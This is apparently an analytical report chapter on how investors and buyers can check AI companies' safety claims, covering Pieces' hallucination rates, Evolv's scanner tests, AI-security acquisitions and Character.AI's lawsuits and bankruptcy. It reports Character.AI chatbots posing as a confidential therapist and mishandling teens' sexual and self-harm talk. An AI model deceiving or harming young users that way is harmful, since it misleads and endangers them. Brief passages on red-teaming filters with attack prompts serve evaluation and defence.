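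Bills and payroll can help verify what a company says about its safety work, though they can't reveal a harmful answer that nobody noticed. If a startup claims that outside experts spent 2,000 hours attacking its model, it should have invoices or payroll records for those hours. If it claims to have run a million test prompts, its computing records should match. An investor could check both in an afternoon and would catch a company that had invented its testing programme. The records would not show that the experts tried the right attacks, or that the company fixed what they found.

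It is also still useful for investors to buy the product through ordinary customer accounts. A company could give investors a version with stricter filters than its customers get, much as Nate allegedly gave investors' orders priority. Running the same few hundred difficult requests through an investor's account and an anonymous customer's account would reveal a large difference, but it wouldn't rule out a rare fault that both versions share.

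## Pieces Technologies and Evolv: disputed safety figures

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised an error rate so low that a few weeks of ordinary testing could not have confirmed it. Evolv Technology sells AI scanners for detecting concealed weapons. Large knives got past its scanner so often that a handful of trials would probably have revealed the problem, but Evolv withheld the report containing those results from the public.

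### How Pieces measured its error rate

The Pieces software condenses as many as 6,000 pages of notes, lab results and monitor readings about a patient into about 150 words, according to D Magazine. Doctors and nurses can use the summary when they hand the patient over to colleagues. A hallucination in the summary might be a diagnosis that isn't in the patient's record.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. The company said it guaranteed this rate by contract and was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. It did not define "severe" in the announcement or say how many summaries anyone had checked. D Magazine then reported that 0.1% of the summaries "have errors", although the company's figure covered only severe hallucinations.

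Pieces later advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a severe rate below one in 100,000, Healthcare Dive reports. The two limits are equal, and they are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. The software may have improved that much, or someone may have mistakenly added a percent sign to the 2023 rate, which Pieces had also written as "<.001". There is no public evidence of such a mistake, but an investor who noticed the matching digits would have had good reason to ask for the data behind both the 2023 figure and the later one.

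A company spokesperson described the method to Healthcare Dive:

1. The system selects summaries at random.
2. A second AI compares each one with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination.
3. A physician reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the error is real and severe, and corrects it.

The physician never sees a summary that the second AI passes, so the reported rate leaves out every error the second AI misses. If the second AI caught only one severe hallucination in ten, the true rate would be ten times the reported rate. Pieces does not appear to have published what share the second AI catches.

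The rate also depends on whether Pieces counted summaries or patients. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of those summaries would contain a severe hallucination, and if each concerned a different patient, 1.4% of patients would be affected. A hospital might care more about the rate per patient than the rate per summary.

A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, which can be more common. Stanford (2026) collected physicians' feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted with a different AI system. Of these, 2% contained hallucinations, 20% had inaccuracies, and 25% had omissions. One physician thought a summary could cause moderate harm because it did not mention that the patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided that the omission posed no risk. A rate for severe errors would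 therefore have depended on which physician did the rating.

### The Texas settlement

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. In the press release, he said investigators had found "deceptive claims" that put the public interest at risk. The settlement itself uses weaker language. According to the lawyers Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), Texas found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company's statements "may have violated" the state's deceptive trade practices law.

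Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products, and pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The lack of a common system is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a standard, but it also means that hospitals could not compare the company's rate with a competitor's.

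Pieces paid no penalty under the settlement. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Singer and colleagues suggest that companies buying AI turn these terms into due diligence questions, and an investor could do the same.

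The settlement gave investors little new evidence, however, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the advertised rate was true. Pieces can comply by not advertising a rate. Texas did not announce a corrected rate, and the attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Pieces said it had given the state an interview and extensive documents, including its calculations.

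### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose a share *p* of all summaries contain a severe hallucination, and reviewers check *n* summaries chosen at random. If the reviewers never miss an error, the chance that they find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, they need a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

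Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate *p* of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding any severe hallucinations. If they catch only a share *s* of the errors, the number rises to 3/(*s* × *p*), so reviewers who catch half would need 600,000. If reviewers catch every error, finding one would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries, and finding two would raise it to about 630,000.

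Checking a summary properly can be slow. In research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The table applies that time to the three rates Pieces mentioned.

| Severe hallucination rate | Error-free summaries needed | If reviewers catch half of errors | Hours to check the smaller sample |
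|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 (claimed in 2023) | 3,000 | 6,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 (claimed later) | 300,000 | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 (the company's goal) | 3 million | 6 million | 4.6 million |

Checking 300,000 summaries would cost $46 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Pieces' summaries are short, so ten minutes each might be enough, but that would still cost $5 million.

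Using an AI to screen the summaries first, as Pieces did, makes a sample of this size practical. The company had produced 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, so 300,000 would have been about 6% of its output. But it is hard to measure how many errors the screen misses. Physicians could recheck the summaries it passes, but severe errors among those should be so rare that they would again need an enormous sample. Planting known errors would take less work. If Pieces inserted 200 severe hallucinations into real summaries and the screen flagged 180, its catch rate would be about 90%, and the required sample would grow to about 333,000. This estimate would probably be optimistic, since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

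Disproving such a claim takes much less work than confirming it. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe hallucination. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be only 3%, so a single confirmed case would be strong evidence against the advertised rate. At ten minutes per summary, the check would take 500 hours, far more than a typical venture fund spends on a whole deal, but a hospital group with thousands of staff could manage it.

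### Pieces' investors and its buyer

Pieces raised money before and after it began advertising its error rate. It raised $25.7 million in January 2020, well before it made the claim. Dallas Innovates' *Pieces Technologies Closes $25.7M Series B Funding Round* lists Concord Health Partners, a healthcare investment firm, as the lead investor and two hospital systems, Children's Health of Dallas and OSF HealthCare, as existing shareholders.

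All three invested again in the next round, along with the venture fund Rittenhouse Ventures. Pieces Technologies (2024) announced this $25 million round on 10 September 2024, eight days before Texas announced the settlement. The announcement mentioned neither the investigation nor the error rate. Pieces almost certainly knew about the investigation by then and may have told its investors privately. Part of the $25 million came from converting loans into shares, so some of the money may have arrived much earlier.

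Children's Health was a customer as well as an investor, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Children's Health Among Participants in Pieces' $25M Funding Round* (2024). It could compare the summaries with its own patients' records, which few venture funds could do. It isn't publicly known whether it made a systematic comparison before investing. Other investors might reasonably have been reassured by a hospital's decision to invest, but a hospital can like a product because it saves nurses time without knowing whether severe errors occur once in 1,000 summaries or once in 100,000.

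Smarter Technologies, which sells automation software to hospitals, bought Pieces in September 2025. The price is undisclosed, according to LevinPro's *Smarter Technologies Buys Pieces Technologies and Launches SmarterNotes*. On the same day, Smarter Technologies (2025) launched a product that it said would ensure "every note is accurate, compliant, and optimized for reimbursement". Taken literally, this promises an error rate of zero, a stronger claim than Pieces ever advertised. But it includes no number or definition of accuracy, so customers have less to test than they had with Pieces' old claim. There is no public account of whether Smarter Technologies checked Pieces' error rate before the purchase.

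### Evolv's two test reports

Evolv's main product, Evolv Express, uses sensors and machine learning to detect guns, knives and bombs while people walk through with their phones and keys. Stadiums, theme parks and schools use it. Evolv went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, which had no operations and had raised money from shareholders to merge with a private company.

In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv announced the results in early 2022. The scanner scored 2.84 out of 3 overall, where 3 means it met the requirements with no suggested improvements and 1 means it partially met them.

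That average is a weak measure of weapon detection, because only five of the 13 categories Evolv listed concerned detection. The other eight concerned alarm signals, crowd speed or software. The 2.7 score for iron and steel weapons was itself an average across handguns, gun parts, knives, pipes and standard test pieces, so it could hide one very poor result. For example, five scores of 3.0 and one of 1.3 average out to 2.7.

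Large knives scored 1.3, but this figure was in a longer private report that BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes. The public report was 25 pages long and the private one 52, according to NBC Chicago. The private report came out in autumn 2022 only because someone mistakenly released it to IPVM, a security technology publication, in response to a public records request. When NBC later asked for a copy, the university refused.

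Evolv's scanner missed large knives in ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%), according to Techdirt's *Safety Last*, which cites the BBC. The sample is too small to give a precise miss rate, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from 24% to 61%. Even the lowest rate in that range is a serious problem, because it means missing about one large knife in four. NBC Chicago reports a 58% detection rate, which is the same result, but for knives overall, so it is unclear whether the figure also covers smaller ones.

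The scanner detected most guns, but NBC Chicago reports that it missed two micro-compact handguns on two attempts. If those were the only attempts, the true miss rate for such guns could be from about 16% to 100%. The BBC reports that the scanner detected many types of gun every time. If testers carried one of those guns through 24 times, as they did with the knives, even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%.

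IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, alleges that Evolv paid for the test, that neither side disclosed the payment, and that the centre let Evolv set the criteria and heavily edit the final report. Evolv had told the public that it developed the criteria "in cooperation with the NCS4", and described the report as "third party support" for its scanner. IPVM is a persistent critic of Evolv, which had refused to let it test the scanner, so readers may want to treat its wording with some caution. Even so, the two sets of scores are enough to show that the public version hid a bad result.

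Evolv had a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because a list of weapons that get past a scanner would help an attacker. But it could have published one detection rate for all knives without naming any knife model. That rate would have shown schools choosing a scanner that knives were a weakness, while giving attackers very little help in deciding which knife to bring.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

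On 26 November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, filed a complaint accusing Evolv of making false or unsupported claims that its scanner detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and worked better than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanner had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and cited a 50% false alarm rate. Raising a scanner's sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

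Evolv had already agreed to settle. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company pays nothing but may not misrepresent the scanner's performance or any test results. Certain schools could also cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. All five commissioners voted for the case, although Holyoak opposed the right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). The court appears to have approved the settlement, but the FTC still lists the case as pending.

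Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The settlement does not establish how well the scanner works. But the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count as covering "unsubstantiated" claims as well as false ones. A company can therefore face an FTC complaint for advertising a figure it cannot support, even if nobody proves the figure false.

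Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that many schools kept their scanners. Their decision is weak evidence that the scanners catch weapons, because staff see every false alarm but usually learn of a missed knife only if someone finds or uses it. An investor who calls customers for references would face the same limitation.

Evolv also claimed that the British government had tested its technology, then changed the wording to "better reflect the process taken", according to a BBC story republished by 21st Century Chronicle. The SEC had opened its own investigation the month before. Shareholders brought a class action in 2024, alleging that Evolv had misled them about how well the scanner worked. A private report recording ten missed knives would be useful evidence of what managers knew during any period when they had it.

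### What Evolv's investors could have obtained

The merger's investors probably could not have read either NCS4 report. The test took place in October 2021, and the merger had apparently closed by September, since Evolv filed its own prospectus that month. The investors could have asked for Evolv's internal test results or arranged their own test.

Testing the scanner would have taken an investor far less work than searching for a one-in-100,000 error in medical summaries. If the scanner already missed large knives 42% of the time, five walks with one would have had a 93% chance of producing at least one miss. A fuller test could have used ten kinds of weapon, each carried through 60 times, which would take ten hours at one walk a minute. A weapon that the scanner caught every time would have a miss rate below about 5%. The investor would also need a few hundred walks with laptops and umbrellas,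 at the same sensitivity setting, to measure false alarms.

Not every investor could have arranged a scanner test. Ordinary shareholders in a shell company usually get a merger document, a vote and the option to take their money back, but no access to the product. Large investors who buy shares as part of the merger have more bargaining power. Motorola, which Hunterbrook describes as a long-time partner of Evolv and the anchor of the deal, was probably in the best position to test a scanner, but whether it did isn't public.

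Evolv demanded a confidentiality agreement from anyone who wanted to see the full NCS4 report, according to IPVM's *Smart Metal / "Weapon" Detectors Tutorial*. A stadium could sign one and use the report to choose a scanner, but an investor who signed in early 2022 might have learned something important that the market did not know. Insider trading law could then have stopped them from buying or selling Evolv's shares. IPVM posted the report that autumn, two years before the FTC acted, and any investor could then read the results.

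### Who controls a test report

Even an honest test can be less informative if the company being tested chooses which results to publish. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of scanners on the market are poor, and that a poor scanner passes a test 30% of the time and a good one 90%. If testers publish every result, a scanner that passes has about an 8% chance of being poor. If each company can commission up to three tests and publish only a pass, the chance rises to about 14%.

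An investor who pays for a test can avoid this with a contract that guarantees the full report, including the number of attempts and failures in each category, whatever the result. The company should be able to correct factual mistakes but not replace the counts with an average. It should also be able to ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, as long as the report describes the kind of detail removed.

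When a company commissions its own tests, investors could use their contract for continuing information rights to demand every outside report, including drafts from before the company's edits. If the company is listed, the public would need the same information, so the tester needs the right to publish without the company's approval. Whether the tester has that right also matters in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The tester must also be willing to publish, which is harder if it depends on the company for its next contract.

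## What buyers checked: AI security companies and Character.AI

An acquirer can usually demand far more evidence than Evolv's shareholders or Pieces' customers could. Since 2024, several large technology companies have bought startups that sell filters and tests for AI models, and most of these buyers had engineers who could test what they were buying. The transactions involving Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional and real characters, were less typical. Google licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024, and the rest of the company went to auction in December 2026.

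### F5 and CalypsoAI

F5, a Seattle company whose products route and protect internet traffic, said on 11 September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. CalypsoAI, whose operations are mostly in Dublin, sells guardrails and red-teaming. The guardrails filter what passes between a company's AI model and its users, and are meant to block requests that try to make the model misbehave and answers that leak confidential data. For red-teaming, CalypsoAI's AI agents attack a customer's model and give it a risk score.

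In its announcement, F5 argued that traditional firewalls could not keep up with how large companies were adopting AI. It also named CalypsoAI's investors, including Paladin Capital Group, the venture firm behind the safety pledge that 21 funds signed. The announcement does not mention any test of the product by F5.

The only public account of F5's checks comes from an interview with its chief product officer, John Maddison, in SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). Maddison said F5 had looked closely at about two dozen AI companies and that CalypsoAI had "the best inference model protection" (protection for a model in use). He also said CalypsoAI had won head-to-head deployments against a leading security provider. He gave no figures, and it isn't clear whether F5, CalypsoAI or a customer ran the comparison. That provider specialised in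 protecting models during training, so CalypsoAI's win at filtering live requests is weak evidence of how it compares with other filter makers.

The announcement also says that CalypsoAI tests models against more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month. That figure measures how much testing the company does. To judge how well its product works, a buyer would need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, as with Evolv's scanner.

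False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, it stops 990 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so 91% of the requests it stops are harmless. A customer whose users complain about these blocks may lower the filter's sensitivity, and the 99% figure would then no longer apply.

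The same filter also protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Independent researchers have found that published defences are often weaker than they appeared in their authors' own tests.

F5 was well placed to test CalypsoAI's filter itself. It had already built a gateway for AI traffic, so it could have put the filter behind the gateway and measured false alarms on realistic requests. It could also have hired outside specialists to attack the filter at the settings customers use and record every attempt. If that had cost $100,000, it would have been less than 0.1% of the acquisition price. F5 may have done all of this without saying so.

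### What the accounts can and cannot show

F5 completed the purchase on 26 September, 15 days after announcing it. F5's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives the price as $145.2 million in cash. F5 assigned $16.9 million, about 12%, to developed technology and $14.2 million to other net assets. The remaining $114.2 million, about 79%, is goodwill, the part of a purchase price not assigned to any separately identifiable asset.

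F5 may have thought the filter was worth more than 12% of the price. Most of the goodwill, according to the annual report, reflects the benefits F5 expects from combining the two businesses and intangible assets that accounting rules don't let it list separately, such as a skilled workforce. About two-thirds of CalypsoAI's employees were engineers, and Maddison told SiliconANGLE that F5 was excited about the talent it was gaining. The accounts don't separate the value of those engineers from the value of selling CalypsoAI's products to F5's existing customers.

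Accountants usually value software by estimating the income it will bring in, so the $16.9 million isn't a test result either. A mediocre filter that sells well can be worth more on paper than an excellent one that doesn't. F5 will write the technology off over about four years, based on expected cash flows. That schedule gives some idea of how long F5 expects to earn money from the current software, but not of how many attacks the software stops.

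F5 could not have taken much reassurance from CalypsoAI's sales. It described CalypsoAI's revenue as immaterial and assigned no separate value to its customer relationships. All the businesses F5 bought that year brought only $789,000 in customer prepayments combined. A young company can have a good product and few customers, but without a long customer list, F5 had less evidence from everyday use and more reason to test the filter itself.

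The notes on the purchase do not explain why the price fell from $180 million to $145.2 million. One possibility is that F5 promised some of the money to employees on condition that they stayed. American accounting rules generally treat such payments as wages, not as part of the purchase price. F5's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, gives the same breakdown and still calls it preliminary.

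In October 2025, less than three weeks after its purchase of CalypsoAI closed, F5 disclosed that a nation-state hacker had had long-term access to its systems. A shareholder has since sued, alleging that F5 misled investors about its cybersecurity, which F5 denies. The breach has no known connection with CalypsoAI. But it shows that even a security company can misjudge its own defences, which is a reason not to treat such a company's choice of supplier as proof that the supplier's product works.

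### Four other purchases

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and OpenAI have made similar purchases. None is known to have published the results of any tests it ran before buying, though all four employ people who could have run them. Each startup had also released something a buyer could examine before negotiating.

| Buyer and startup | Price | What anyone could examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|
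| Cisco and Robust Intelligence, 2024 | Not disclosed | Research papers on attacking language models |
| Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, 2025 | Not disclosed; press estimate of about $500 million | Open-source scanning tools |
| F5 and CalypsoAI, 2025 | $145.2 million in cash | A public ranking of AI models by security |
| Check Point and Lakera, 2025 | About $190 million, net of cash | A public game in which players try to trick a chatbot |
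| OpenAI and Promptfoo, 2026 | Not disclosed | Open-source testing software |

The estimate for Protect AI comes from the news site GeekWire, as cited in Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). Check Point gave the price of Lakera in its fourth-quarter 2025 results.

Promptfoo was probably the easiest of the five to check. Its main product is a tool for testing other systems, and anyone can download the code, so OpenAI could run it on its own models and count how many real weaknesses it found. A filter is harder to judge because the buyer has to estimate how well it will block attacks nobody has invented yet. Lakera's game collected many attacks from the public, which are useful for training a filter. But if Lakera had also used those attacks to measure the filter, the score would have been too high, so a buyer should ask for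 a test on attacks the startup has never seen.

These buyers also had less reason than a venture fund to care about the current version of the product. A large security company can rebuild a weak filter if it has bought a good team and a good collection of attack data. The purchase may therefore make sense even if the filter is weak, so the price isn't evidence that the filter customers use today is strong.

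### Terms for what a buyer cannot test

None of the five contracts appears to be public, so it isn't known which contractual protections these buyers obtained.

A representation about test records would be easier to enforce than a general one that the filter is effective. The sellers could confirm that a schedule lists the date, settings and result of every test of a named version in the past two years, including abandoned tests and tests by customers. If an unfavourable test later turned up, the buyer would only have to prove that the schedule had left it out. A second representation could cover known ways to bypass the filter that the company had not yet fixed.

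Time limits weaken these promises. In smaller deals, with closing payments of up to $50 million, representations last a median of 15 months after closing, according to the *July 2026 M&A Insights Newsletter* (2026) from SRS Acquiom, which handles payments and escrow for mergers. If a hidden flaw in a filter had a 3% chance of being discovered each month, the chance of discovering it within 15 months would be only 37%. The buyer would bear the loss in the other 63% of cases unless it had negotiated a longer period.

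The same newsletter reports earnouts, which tie part of the price to later results, in 35% of deals of up to $25 million and 29% of those between $25 million and $50 million. Most earnouts depend on sales or profit, which could reward the sellers for aggressively marketing a weak filter. The buyer of an AI startup could instead base the earnout on a blind test of the filter a year after closing, run by a firm both sides chose beforehand. The sellers would reasonably object if the buyer had cut the engineering budget or changed the software, so the contract would need to specify which version the firm tests.

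Insurance affects how much the sellers have at stake. SRS Acquiom's *2025 Deal Terms Study* (2025) found insurance against false representations in about 42% of private-company deals from 2024, up from 38% in 2023. The true share is probably a little higher, because buyers don't always disclose a policy. These surveys cover only deals that SRS Acquiom worked on, across all industries, so AI deals may differ. The study's successor, which Wallen introduces in *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2026), covers more than 2,300 acquisitions worth $569 billion.

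Seyfarth's *2025 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2025) reports that when a buyer has insurance, the sellers usually put much less money in escrow and face much lower caps on what they might have to repay. On a $150 million sale, for example, a 10% escrow would leave $15 million of the sellers' money at risk, while a 0.5% escrow would leave $750,000. The law firm adds that buyers use insurance to make their bids more attractive. In "no survival" deals, the sellers' representations end at closing, and the buyer typically has to claim on its policy if one turns out to be false. Sellers with so little at stake have less reason to search their own files for bad test results, though they could still be liable for deliberate fraud.

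Insurers also tend to exclude problems the buyer already knows about, as Kennedys' *Negotiating transaction documents in 2026* notes. A buyer that tests a filter thoroughly and finds a weakness may therefore lose cover for it, while a buyer that never looked could still claim. Insurers try to limit such claims by reviewing the buyer's due diligence and excluding subjects it skipped. Some have also begun to exclude AI risks, and a broad exclusion would leave the buyer without cover for a false safety claim even if it had checked carefully.

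A special escrow can fill this gap by holding money against a single identified problem. SRS Acquiom (2025) reports that closer due diligence is leading buyers to use special escrows more often. If a test shows that a filter works badly in Japanese, for example, the buyer could hold back the estimated cost of fixing it and release the money once the filter passes an agreed test. The buyer would then benefit from finding the problem before signing.

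Retention payments reward key staff for staying after the sale, often for a few years. They matter for AI security because a filter needs constant updates and the engineers who built it know its weak points. But a payment that depends only on staying doesn't reward engineers for admitting flaws, and those who expect a large payment have a reason to keep quiet until the deal closes. A buyer could reduce this pressure by interviewing engineers privately and promising that honest answers won't affect their payments.

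### Character.AI's backers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021, after working on chatbots at Google. In March 2023 the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had almost no revenue, but millions of people were using its free public version.

Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 in the United States, and said it banned sexual content and used filters to enforce the ban. Its investors could have tested the chatbots without the company's help. A few adults could have opened accounts with a teenager's date of birth, talked to popular characters for several hours each, and counted how often the chatbots turned the conversation to sex or handled talk of self-harm badly. The conversations would have needed to be long, because a chatbot that behaves well for ten messages can still behave badly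 after 200. It isn't publicly known whether any investor tried this.

Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, later ran a similar check and found a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised to keep whatever users told it private (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company could store those conversations, and in 2026 it offered users' chats for sale. The check shows that outsiders could discover serious problems with an ordinary account, though an investor might not have found the same fault in 2023, when the software was different.

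In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Other families followed with lawsuits over deaths and other harm to children. The company said it took users' safety very seriously and added protections for teenagers. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It described its measures as "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

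In a court notice in October 2026, state attorneys general alleged that Character.AI knew much earlier that its chatbots posed serious risks, but still marketed the product as harmless entertainment. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the notice. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, an investor might have learned more by asking for internal incident reports than by holding any number of test conversations.

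### Google's licence

In August 2024, two months before Garcia's lawsuit, Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models and hired both founders and some of their researchers. Character.AI used much of the payment, reported to be about $2.7 billion, to buy back its shareholders' shares at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion. An investor that had bought in at a $1 billion valuation would have received roughly two and a half times its money in about 17 months, even if it had skipped the safety checks.

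Google probably knew more about the founders' work than any other buyer could have. Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot there and left after Google declined to release it to the public, partly over safety concerns, according to press reports. Google would therefore have known that its own staff had once thought similar technology too risky to launch. But to learn how Character.AI's teenage users were faring three years later, it would have had to request complaints, moderation records and samples of conversations. It is not publicly known whether it did. Google has said that it had no part in designing or managing Character.AI's product.

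A licence gives the buyer less reason to ask for such records. In a merger, the buyer ends up owning a company that may owe compensation to people it has already harmed, so complaints and incident reports directly affect the price. Under a licence, that company stays separate and keeps its debts, users and lawsuits. The buyer mainly needs to know that the models work, that the company has the right to license them, and that the researchers will join the licensee, none of which depends much on whether a teenager was mistreated.

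Suppose there is a 10% chance that a startup has caused hidden harm that will cost $500 million, and that a thorough review would uncover it 60% of the time. The review saves a buyer in a merger, which takes on the whole cost, an average of $30 million. If a licensee thinks there is only a 20% chance that a court would make it pay, the review saves it an average of $6 million. If the review costs $10 million, including the cost of delay, it is worth doing for the buyer but not for the licensee, even though the harm to users is the same in both cases.

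Neither a merger nor a licensing deal creates a general legal duty to investigate whether a product is safe for its users, but a merger involves more steps at which someone might ask about safety. A merger usually requires a shareholder vote, and a large one requires a filing with the competition authorities before it closes. The merger contract typically includes long lists of lawsuits, complaints and regulatory inquiries. A licensing deal can avoid some of these steps, although officials may still investigate one that they think is effectively a merger.

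The licence did not protect Google from being sued. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims against Google. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no trial decided how much Google had known or whether it was responsible. A company considering such a deal now has at least some reason to raise the 20% figure in the example above.

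The deal also changed Character.AI, which continued to serve its users. By 2025 it had a staff of 70, a new chief executive, 20 million monthly users and costs of millions of dollars a month, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Its founders and some of its best researchers were working on Google's Gemini models. A buyer that cared about the remaining users could have made the licence conditional on the company keeping enough safety staff and money to protect them. There is no public sign that Google's agreement included such a condition.

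### The bankruptcy sale

Character.AI spent part of 2025 looking for a buyer or for new funding at a valuation above $1 billion. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company held talks with possible buyers and bankers. The families' lawsuits were already public by then. No such deal followed, for reasons that aren't public, and the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026.

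| Date | Deal | What a buyer or backer could already know |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $150 million of venture funding at a $1 billion valuation | The public product and the founders' record at Google |
| August 2024 | Google's licence, reportedly about $2.7 billion | The same, plus internal records if Google asked for them; no lawsuit over a death yet |
| 2025 | Unsuccessful search for a buyer or funding above $1 billion | The families' lawsuits |
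| December 2026 | Winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval | Two years of litigation and the states' court filings |

The company planned to sell its assets under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a buyer take assets "free and clear" of earlier debts and claims if the sale meets certain conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. This attracts bidders and raises money for creditors, who may include people the company has harmed. But a buyer that can avoid earlier claims has less reason to investigate them. The buyer still needs to know whether the product is dangerous, because it can be liable for harm after the sale.

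Bankruptcy also removes most of the contractual protections a buyer would have in an ordinary purchase. The seller usually offers its assets "as is", with few representations that last beyond closing, because it will soon have no money to pay a claim. Bidders must therefore rely on what they can check before the auction. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after filing.

State officials wanted checks on the buyer as well. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first known bid, for $10 million, came from a company formed the day before, and that the agreement put no privacy limits on the buyer. A company that new has no record of handling children's data to examine, though its age alone isn't suspicious, because buyers often set up a new company for a purchase.

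The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They said that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Officials also said the sale would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, American bankruptcy law allows a sale that breaks the policy only after the court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman and held a hearing.

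Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation. It said the service would keep running and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

That exception is also a safety claim that someone needs to verify. Character.AI can leave out only the accounts it recognises as belonging to minors, and children often give a false date of birth. If an independent reviewer examined 300 randomly chosen "adult" accounts and found no sign of a child, the rule of three would let the reviewer be 95% confident only that children held fewer than about 1% of all "adult" accounts. Among 20 million users, that could still mean nearly 200,000 children.

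Leaving out the chats may also fail to remove what the company's models learned from them. Jones argued that the models may derive from data the company had no right to collect, and urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built them. A careful buyer would also want to know, because a regulator could later order it to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data. The buyer could ask for a record of which conversations went into each model and whether any came from minors. If Character.AI had kept no such record, the buyer would have to lower its bid, retrain the models or accept the risk.

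## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised, and what a prospectus tells investors

Like Character.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about their own conduct. The two companies compete to build the most capable AI models, and both later raised far more money. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to safety research, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus shows how a developer writes about safety when investors can sue it over a false statement.

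### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in July 2023, it pledged part of its computing power, or compute, to the work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the first, OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, OpenAI spreads the same 20% over four years, assigns it to superintelligence alignment, and expects many teams to contribute.

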